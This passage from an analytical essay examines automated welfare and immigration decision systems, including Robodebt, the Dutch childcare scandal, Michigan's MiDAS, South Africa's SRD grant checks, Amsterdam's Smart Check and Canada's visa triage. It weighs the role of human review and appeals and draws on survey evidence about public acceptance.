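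According to Mortgage Business, the government claimed A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people. Not all of them paid, but The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, about A$2,000 each.

Government lawyers advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that the law didn't allow debts based on averaging alone. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the scheme carried on even though numerous tribunal decisions later rejected the method. Each ruling helped only the person who had appealed. The tribunal didn't publish the rulings, and the department could accept a defeat in one case while sending the same demand to everyone else. The department stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, when the government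 conceded a Federal Court case brought by a recipient, Deanna Amato.

In 2020 the government settled a class action and, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. The New Daily reported that the settlement was worth A$1.2 billion, mostly refunds and cancelled debts, with only A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, after the inquiry uncovered evidence of what officials knew.

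The inquiry's July 2023 report contains 57 recommendations. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, quoted the inquiry's main finding that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commission's view that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. In RMIT University's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, the researcher Nataliya Ilyushina says that the machine didn't fail, and blames people for misjudging what it could do. Both views seem right. Officials had sometimes averaged incomes before 2015, and an official under orders to accept averages would have billed the woman for the same A$2,600. But an official who had to ring her employer first would have learned that the job ended in December.

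The phone call also limited how much damage a bad method could do. When staff did the work, the department investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year. At its peak, the automated scheme produced about 20,000 letters a week.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a benefit towards childcare, and parents pay the rest. For years, if a parent couldn't prove she had paid her full share, the authority demanded the whole year's benefit back. It has since recognised tens of thousands of parents as victims, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

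Many accounts focus on the authority's biased algorithm. From 2013, the authority used a model trained on earlier cases to score applications, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Until 2018, the model's inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that using this information was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) adds that the officials didn't know why an application's score was high.

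The model affected whom the authority checked, but not how much it demanded from them. In a hypothetical case, a year of childcare costs €12,000, of which the benefit covers €10,000. The mother should pay the other €2,000 but has receipts for only €1,800. The authority's rule would reclaim the full €10,000, while a proportionate rule would reclaim about €167, a sixtieth of the benefit, because the missing €200 is a sixtieth of the cost.

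Suppose the authority checked 1,000 parents in her position. If the model chose them, 600 might be foreign citizens, compared with perhaps 200 if a lottery did. The lottery would be much fairer, but the families would owe €10 million in total either way. Under the proportionate rule, they would owe €167,000. The model's discrimination was a serious wrong, but the debts were ruinous because of the rule the authority applied.

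People applied that rule at every stage. Officials labelled parents as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders, which barred them from affordable repayment plans. When investigators suspected a childcare agency, they stopped the benefits of parents who used it. They also searched records by nationality when looking for organised fraud. In 2017 a lawyer inside the authority warned that it had treated parents unlawfully, but her superiors set the warning aside. The highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019, when it ruled that the law had always allowed a milder one.

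A parliamentary committee's 2020 report on the scandal, *Unprecedented Injustice*, blamed ministers, parliament, officials and judges. The case weakens the argument that a human decision-maker is a safeguard. Parents could write to officials and appeal to judges, but most of those officials and judges thought the law left them no choice.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency launched its MiDAS system in October 2013. The system compared claimants' statements with employers' reports, and when the two conflicted, it could find a claimant guilty of fraud without any official looking at the case. One of its methods spread a worker's pay evenly over three months, the same error as Robodebt on a smaller scale.

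Fraud requires intent, which a mismatch between two records can't establish. To determine intent, the agency used an online questionnaire that asked claimants, among other things, whether they had deliberately given false information. It posted many of these questionnaires to online accounts that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended. If someone didn't answer within about ten days, MiDAS recorded fraud. The penalty was four times the disputed amount, so a person wrongly accused of taking $1,000 would owe $5,000 before interest. The state could seize wages and tax refunds to collect it.

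When the state first reviewed about 22,000 of the automated findings, it withdrew 93% of them. A fuller review in 2017 found that 85% of the roughly 40,000 findings the software had made alone were wrong, compared with 44% of the roughly 22,600 in which staff had taken some part.

This is the closest any of these scandals comes to a comparison of decisions made with and without a human. The comparison is imperfect because staff may have handled different kinds of cases, but the gap of 41 percentage points suggests that human review prevented many false accusations. Staff who started from the system's suspicions still accused an innocent person in more than four cases out of ten, so no agency could defend their review as adequate oversight. Studies of override behaviour give several reasons why such reviewers miss mistakes.

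Claimants could appeal, but only if they knew about the finding in time. Since *Goldberg v. Kelly*, American welfare recipients have been entitled to notice and a hearing before their payments stop, and a notice sent to an account the claimant no longer uses defeats the purpose of that right. Michigan stopped making fraud findings by software alone in 2015. It refunded about $21 million, and in 2022 it agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action by people whose money it had taken.

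### South Africa's bank checks

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month (about US$23) to adults under 60 who can't support themselves. The government introduced it during the pandemic, and about 8 million people now receive it. The social security agency checks applicants' bank accounts every month, and those with a monthly income above R624 don't qualify.

The bank check counts deposits, whatever they are for. An opinion article in Daily Maverick, by a legal centre that took part in the court case, describes an unemployed person who collects money from relatives for an aunt's funeral. If they send R900 and she spends it all on the burial, the system treats her as having R900 to live on and refuses the grant. The same can happen to people who receive a loan or let a relative without a bank account use theirs.

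A second check looks for applicants in government databases of taxpayers, students with state funding and people with unemployment insurance. Both sides in the case accepted that these databases are often out of date, so a student who has lost her funding may still appear to have it.

A refused applicant could appeal, but the rules forbade her to submit any evidence she hadn't given in her application. The woman in the example therefore couldn't send the undertaker's bill. The organisations that brought the case said that 99% of appeals failed and that database errors wrongly excluded a third of eligible people (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). An appeal body that sees the same facts will usually reach the same answer, so the 99% isn't evidence that the refusals were right. The error rate is less certain, because nobody audited a sample of refusals. The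 court papers cite a similar figure of 35%, but it comes from a 2021 report that estimated it from the age of the data and how often people change jobs.

Judge Leonard Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, struck down both automated checks on 23 January 2025. In his view, the state kept the bank check to pay fewer people. He held that "income" means regular money from work, business or investments, and that "financial support" means regular money that a person has a legal right to receive. He also ordered the government to accept applications in person and allow new evidence on appeal.

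That last conclusion is the part of the ruling most open to dispute. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, when stricter rules came in, but the government had also cut the income limit from R595 to R350, so the fall doesn't show how many people the software excluded. An agency can also keep a bad check because it is cheap and nobody has built a better one.

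The government has a serious case for automated checks. The social development department called the bank check "one of the most effective and accurate mechanisms" for finding out what applicants have (Daily Maverick, 2026). The Treasury argued that without it, the state would pay people who don't need the money, at the expense of other public services. AllAfrica's *South Africa* reports that at the appeal hearing on 25 August 2026, the agency's lawyer, Herman van Eeden, predicted "administrative paralysis" if people had to replace the automated process for some 15 million applicants. He accepted that old data could wrongly exclude people but said they could appeal and have it corrected. He also pointed to call centres and self-help kiosks that help applicants, according to SABC News' *SASSA tells court measures are in place to improve SRD grant access* (2026).

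Van Eeden is right about the scale. If an official spent five minutes a month on each of 15 million people, the agency would need more than 8,000 full-time staff for that alone. But instead of relying on software alone or assigning a clerk to every applicant, the agency could keep the automatic check and have people review only disputed refusals. If 500,000 applicants a month disputed a refusal and each dispute took 15 minutes, about 830 staff could handle them. These figures are guesses.

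Cost is the government's other main argument. The Treasury's lawyer told the appeal judges that the changes the organisations want could cost between R93 billion and R139 billion a year, depending on how far the grant and the income limit rise. AllAfrica's *South Africa* (2026), a later report on the mini-budget, gives a Treasury estimate that the grant's annual cost could double, from about R36 billion to R74 billion, if the ruling stands. But much of this expense would come from raising the grant and the income limit, not from checking deposits properly. The organisations' lawyer, Jason Brickhill, said that a government that wants fewer recipients should openly change who qualifies. This seems right, because voters can argue about an income limit but can't see when a program has counted a funeral collection as income.

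The appeal judges hadn't ruled by 25 November 2026, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). The government has put off its plans for a permanent replacement until they do.

Having a person decide would have helped the woman only if the rule had been different. The state's lawyers defended counting loans and gifts as income, so a clerk who followed their reading would have refused her even after hearing about the funeral. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley notes in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that automated decisions are "not inherently unlawful" but need monitoring. In this case, the definition of income needs correcting first, followed by the ban on new evidence.

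### The model that Amsterdam dropped

Amsterdam tried to avoid the Dutch tax authority's mistakes. Its Smart Check model was meant to pick out welfare applications that deserved a closer look, and the city hoped to investigate fewer people and treat them more equally. A joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw described the project in 2025.

The city chose a type of model that let staff inspect how it worked. The model used 15 facts about an applicant and left out nationality and sex. The city also hired outside experts and consulted a council of welfare recipients, which opposed the whole idea. A flag would lead a caseworker to investigate but wouldn't by itself stop anyone's benefit.

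The developers trained the model on about 3,400 old investigations and then tested it for bias. It wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others, even though its data did not include that background. Other facts in the data can stand in for nationality, and the old investigations reflected caseworkers' choices. The developers gave some old cases more weight and others less until the difference had largely disappeared.

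In 2023 the city ran a pilot on about 1,600 real applications, which caseworkers also assessed. The model was biased again, this time wrongly flagging women and Dutch citizens more often. It also flagged more people than the caseworkers did and was no better at finding the applications that needed investigation. The city had wanted fewer and fairer investigations, and it ended the project that November because the pilot suggested it would get neither.

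The pilot is better evidence against this model than against fraud models in general. If the model wrongly flags 10 of 100 honest applicants in a group, the sample is so small that the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 17%. Small differences between groups could therefore be due to chance. The caseworkers' judgement was also an imperfect standard, since they could miss the same problems as the model.

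Critics can fairly say that the city did nearly everything experts recommend and still failed. Supporters can fairly say that it discovered the failure in three months, before the model had ruined anyone, whereas Australia took more than four years. But nobody would have tested caseworkers for bias in this way, and the applicants went back to the caseworkers whose old decisions were the source of the first version's bias.

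### Causes compared

| Case | Unlawful rule | Bad data | Learned bias | Absent review | No workable appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Yes | Yes: yearly pay used for fortnights | No | Yes, in most cases | Partly: appeals succeeded one at a time |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Yes, as the court later read the law | Partly: missing receipts | Yes | No: officials reviewed cases | Yes, until 2019 |
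| MiDAS | Yes: fraud without proof of intent | Yes | No | Yes, in about 40,000 findings | Yes, for people who never saw the notice |
| South African grant | Yes, according to the High Court | Yes: old databases, unexplained deposits | No | Yes | Yes: no new evidence |
| Smart Check | No | Partly: past investigations | Yes | No: caseworkers would investigate | Not tested |

Only the Dutch cases involved a model that learned from past decisions. The other three systems caused harm by applying rules that a person wrote, and Robodebt's arithmetic was very simple. Ford's ban on AI in policy might not have covered these systems, but his wish for public rules that people can contest applies well to them. If the Australian government had published its assumption that people earned the same amount every fortnight, any casual worker could have explained why it was wrong.

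Requiring an official to approve each decision would probably have helped most in Michigan and Australia, as long as the official had to gather a new fact, such as the date a job ended. It would have done little for Dutch parents, whose cases officials already handled, or for South Africans under the state's definition of income. Reviewers can correct mistakes about a person's circumstances more easily than rules their superiors insist on.

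When the rule itself is bad, somebody needs the power to stop the whole scheme. Huq would rather spend money on audits than on individual appeals, and Robodebt partly supports him, since the scheme kept running through years of successful appeals. But one recipient's court case finally ended it, and the appeals had shown what was wrong long before. The correction took four years, although Coglianese and Lai expect shared software to be corrected quickly. An agency could combine audits and appeals by counting the appeals it loses. If a tribunal rejected the same method in, say, ten cases, the agency would have to suspend it until a higher court had ruled. The Hague court that struck down SyRI went further and stopped the scheme without waiting for a list of wronged individuals.

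### Failures without software and software without failures

Public inquiries usually examine failures, so these cases are a poor guide to how often automation goes wrong. Austria's family allowance is an automated benefit that works. Since 2015, the civil registry has sent the details of each birth to the tax administration, where software checks whether the family qualifies. If the records are sufficient, the family receives the money without applying. Otherwise, the tax office asks the parents for the missing information. No comparable scandal has followed in more than ten years, although that doesn't prove that every payment was correct.

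The Austrian task is easier, since a birth is a recorded fact that few people dispute. The design also differs from Robodebt's in a way other agencies could copy. The software can approve a benefit by itself, but incomplete records lead to a request for information rather than a refusal or a debt. When it makes a mistake in a family's favour, the state loses some money, whereas under Robodebt the loss from missing information fell on the person least able to bear it.

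Officials can also cause a scandal with little help from software. In 2019 Norway's welfare agency admitted that it had misread European rules on whether people could receive sickness and similar benefits while staying in another country. It had demanded that people repay these benefits and reported people for fraud. Prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges accepted the agency's reading for years, and dozens of people went to prison for something that was not a crime.

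## What the public accepts

Inquiries into failed systems can establish that an agency broke the law, but not whether people would have accepted a lawful and accurate version of the same system. Surveys can help answer that question. Their results matter most to someone who, like Ford, thinks a government's authority depends on the people it governs, but they also matter for practical reasons. *Fair governance with humans and machines*, an article by Yoan Hermstrüwer and Pascal Langenbach, cites evidence that whether people think a procedure is fair affects whether they see government action as legitimate and comply with the law.

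Public approval doesn't justify a practice, though. Most people don't claim disability benefits, so a majority could approve a program that wrongly refuses disabled people, or reject a tool that would have protected many of them from mistakes. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What do public think about AI* (2023), a British review of earlier research, argues that decisions about AI can't be legitimate without the views of the people it affects most. A national survey may include too few of those people to study their views separately.

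### Answers depend on the use

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), produced with The Alan Turing Institute, is among the more careful recent surveys. In October and November 2024, the researchers questioned 3,513 UK residents from a randomly recruited panel, and 62% of those invited took part. They asked how beneficial people thought each of eight uses of AI would be and, separately, how much each one concerned them.

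In the survey, 91% of respondents saw a benefit in facial recognition for policing, and 39% were concerned about it. For assessing eligibility for welfare, only 47% saw a benefit and 59% were concerned. None of the eight uses in the survey involved scoring the risk of reoffending, so the results can't show what people think of tools like COMPAS.

Concern about welfare decisions had risen from 44% in the first wave. That wave, reported in the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), surveyed more than 4,000 adults in Britain in November 2022. The two samples differ somewhat, so the size of the rise is uncertain. Only 18% of people in the second wave had heard of AI assessing benefit claims, and most of the others were presumably reacting to a short description.

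In the 2024 survey, 66% thought facial recognition would be more accurate than police officers at identifying wanted or missing people, but only 23% thought AI would be more accurate than welfare officers. This difference seems reasonable because a face match has a right answer that someone can often check. The most common worries about AI in welfare, each chosen by 60%, were that staff would rely on it too heavily and that it would fail to account for differences between individuals.

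Think Digital Partners' *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (2025) reports on a later survey, commissioned by the innovation charity Nesta, in which only 28% of more than 2,000 UK adults were comfortable with AI in policing. This may not contradict the enthusiasm for facial recognition, because respondents to the first survey were asked about a tool for finding particular people, while Nesta's respondents were asked about a whole service. "AI in policing" could mean anything from typing up notes to choosing whom to arrest. People can also think a tool is useful and still feel uncomfortable about it.

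Social care shows the same pattern. Only 29% were comfortable with AI there. In separate Nesta research, participants learned about specific tools, and 83% felt positive about social workers using software to take notes. Those participants knew more about the tool, and note-taking leaves the decision to the social worker.

*Public attitudes to data and AI*, an earlier British government survey, asked people to choose between pairs of uses. The use generally influenced their choices more than the risks or benefits attached to it. They were particularly positive about AI that identifies people in need of financial support. An agency could use much the same program to find people in need and to assess their claims, but the first description suggests help and the second suggests a test they might fail. A minister who wants a favourable poll could therefore use the first description.

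To some extent, the public draws a line like Ford's. Ipsos' *Navigating the AI Transition* describes people as uncomfortable with AI assessing welfare benefits or marking exams without human oversight, but open to particular uses that could improve services. The National Center for State Courts (2023) reports that people accept AI in American courts more readily when it gathers initial information. But Ford asks for a ban on recommendations, which goes further than asking for human oversight.

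### Human and robot judges

Surveys of this kind seldom ask people to compare a machine with an official doing the same job. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) made that comparison in two experiments with Americans. Each participant read one story about a man, John Smith, who lost in every version, and rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the procedure was fair. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John got a hearing, and whether anyone could work out how much each factor had counted in the decision. They described both kinds of decision-maker as highly competent.

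The first experiment, with 1,710 people, used a dispute over a $2,500 camera, a bail decision and a sentence for manslaughter. On average, participants rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the human. The second experiment, with 5,086 people, used only the bail decision, and the gap was 0.58 points. The table shows average ratings from the second experiment, calculated from the published regression results.

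| Procedure | Human judge | Algorithm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hearing | 4.59 | 4.08 | 0.52 |
| Hearing | 4.95 | 4.30 | 0.65 |
| Reasoning hard to follow | 4.60 | 4.06 | 0.54 |
| Reasoning easy to follow | 4.94 | 4.32 | 0.62 |

A hearing or clear reasoning made the algorithm seem fairer, and each closed roughly half of the distance to a human judge who didn't offer it. With both, participants rated the algorithm about as fair as a human who offered neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". But the human judge's ratings rose by about as much, so when both judges held a hearing, none of the gap disappeared. (It even looks slightly larger in the table, but that difference could be chance.)

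How strongly people still prefer a human therefore depends on what the human would offer them. A court that already holds bail hearings would still seem less fair if it replaced the judge with an algorithm. A benefits office whose staff decide from paperwork might not seem less fair after switching to software, provided the software let claimants speak and gave reasoning they could follow. Chen and colleagues suggest that hearings before a machine might also be cheaper to provide.

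The result for hearings shows why perceived fairness can't be the only test. In the story, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words for the algorithm, and participants gave higher fairness ratings even though he still lost. An agency might gain the same approval with a machine that politely recorded claimants' statements, even if those statements were never used in the decision.

### Stakes and accuracy

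Chen and colleagues found that the gap did not differ significantly between the three stories. One would expect it to grow with the stakes, since people tell pollsters that they object to machines making important decisions. The estimates did rise, from 0.35 points for the camera to 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the sentence, but the first experiment was too small to provide much evidence of a trend. The gap for the sentence could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.25 points smaller than the gap for the camera to 0.65 points larger. The stories also differed in more than their stakes, since only the sentence required a moral judgement.

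Chen and colleagues estimated that 29% of the gap in the bail experiment came from beliefs about accuracy and 27% from beliefs about how thoroughly the judge had considered the facts. The judge's understanding of John's perspective accounted for 12%, and John's opportunity to voice his arguments for only 2%. These shares depend on strong assumptions that can't be verified with the data. If they are roughly right, evidence that a program makes fewer mistakes could remove part of the public's objection to it. Such evidence wouldn't answer Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's objection, which doesn't depend on accuracy.

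In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, people seemed to care much less about accuracy. The researchers told them that AI systems often aim to be faster and more accurate than humans, but that a particular decision may be impossible to explain. Only 8% thought accuracy mattered more than an explanation, while 62% thought decisions should always come with an explanation. Older people insisted more on explanations and human involvement.

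This preference can be rational. Suppose one program can't explain its decisions and wrongly refuses 20 of every 1,000 claimants, and nobody can correct its mistakes. Another program explains its decisions but wrongly refuses 50. The second program leaves fewer people wrongly refused if its explanations help more than 30 of those 50 get their refusals overturned. If the explanations help only 10, it leaves 40 people wrongly refused instead of 20. The survey didn't measure how many extra mistakes people would accept.

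When the researchers asked what would make people more comfortable with AI, 65% chose a procedure for appealing its decisions and 72% chose laws and regulation. Providing either is easier than assigning an official to every case.

Chen and colleagues didn't test the usual compromise, in which an algorithm advises and a human decides. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found in *Fair governance with humans and machines* that more human oversight can make automated public decisions seem fairer. But the Polish job-centre clerks hardly ever changed the computer's results, so they might have reassured people without protecting many of them. Green's warning about false reassurance therefore applies to surveys too, because they will record that reassurance as public support.

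### Do people who expect unfair treatment prefer machines?

People who expect prejudice from officials have a reason to prefer a program that treats everyone alike, so groups that have suffered discrimination might be more supportive of automation. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 39% of all respondents thought AI would be less likely than welfare officers to discriminate.

In the survey, 57% of Black respondents and 52% of Asian respondents were concerned about facial recognition in policing, compared with 39% of the public. AI that assesses welfare claims concerned 71% of Black respondents, compared with 59% overall. But 80% of both Black and Asian respondents saw a benefit in general-purpose language models, compared with 63% of the public, so they weren't simply suspicious of new technology.

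These figures are less precise than the national ones. The survey included only 198 Black respondents, so the 57% has a margin of error of at least seven percentage points. Black respondents were also more likely than others to think the concerns outweighed the benefits for most uses, but this difference wasn't statistically significant once the researchers accounted for income, age and other characteristics. People on low incomes, however, viewed most uses less favourably even after the same adjustments.

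None of this shows that these groups prefer officials. The researchers asked whether facial recognition was concerning, and a person can distrust both the camera and the officer holding it. People may also expect the same police force to choose the watchlist and respond to the alerts, in which case the software wouldn't free them from police prejudice. A better test would ask people who expect discrimination to rate the same decision made by an official or a program, as Chen and colleagues did with the general public. Chen and colleagues also asked participants how much they trusted legal authorities and put the data online, so somebody could at least check whether the gap between the two ratings is smaller among people with little trust.

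### Waiting for a Canadian visa

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) studied people who had to deal with a real system, whereas survey respondents usually imagine one. Canada's immigration department uses software to sort temporary visa applications by complexity. The software can also find an applicant eligible, but it can't refuse anyone. An officer makes the final decision on every application and isn't told what the software's analysis showed, which should limit automation bias.

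On paper, the system meets many of the demands critics make. It uses a decision tree, a series of simple questions an expert can follow, and the department kept this method partly because more complex models would be harder to explain. Canada's National Research Council reviewed the model and praised its transparency. The official impact assessment rated the system "moderate", the second of four levels, and its effect on rights and freedoms "little to no impact". But the assessment gives little detail on which facts the software uses, and many supporting documents, such as the bias tests, aren't public.

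Das and colleagues compared these documents with 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on immigration. Only about 5% of the posts were specifically about temporary visas. Applicants rarely mentioned an algorithm in these posts. They discussed refusals and delays, and tried to work out the rules from each other's experiences. One asked whether a US visa would speed up the process. Another asked whether C$1,500 was not enough for a friend who had wanted to change planes in Canada, with a layover of about four hours. The friend had reported that amount for the stay, and the refusal letter said that his assets and finances were insufficient.

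The department says an officer made that refusal, since the software can't refuse anyone. So having a human decide didn't give the man an explanation he could use. The National Research Council could follow the decision tree, but that didn't help him either, because he needed to know how much money would have been enough. An agency might keep such thresholds secret to stop applicants from tailoring their answers, but the forum users were already tailoring theirs, based on guesses that may have been wrong.

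The other main complaint was about long waits. Some applicants said the official processing time had risen from about 210 days to more than 390. A pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth, and their earlier applications had been refused. For her, a delay of a few months could matter as much as a refusal, though the impact assessment treats the system's effects as modest and reversible.

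Das and colleagues argue that the sorting mainly benefits people with simple applications, who were already likely to do well, while complicated cases keep waiting. This is plausible, but the posts aren't enough to establish it, because software that handles part of the easy cases could also free officers to deal with the hard ones sooner. Researchers would need to compare waiting times for both groups before and after the software arrived. People who get a visa quickly may also have less reason to post, so the forums probably overrepresent bad experiences.

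A survey of Canadian residents wouldn't solve that problem, because the system sorts applications from overseas. Most of these applicants presumably can't vote in Canada, so even a policy that Canadian voters fully supported would lack the consent of the people it affects most. The department could survey applicants directly, including those it approved, and ask whether they understood the decision and what they had lost by waiting.
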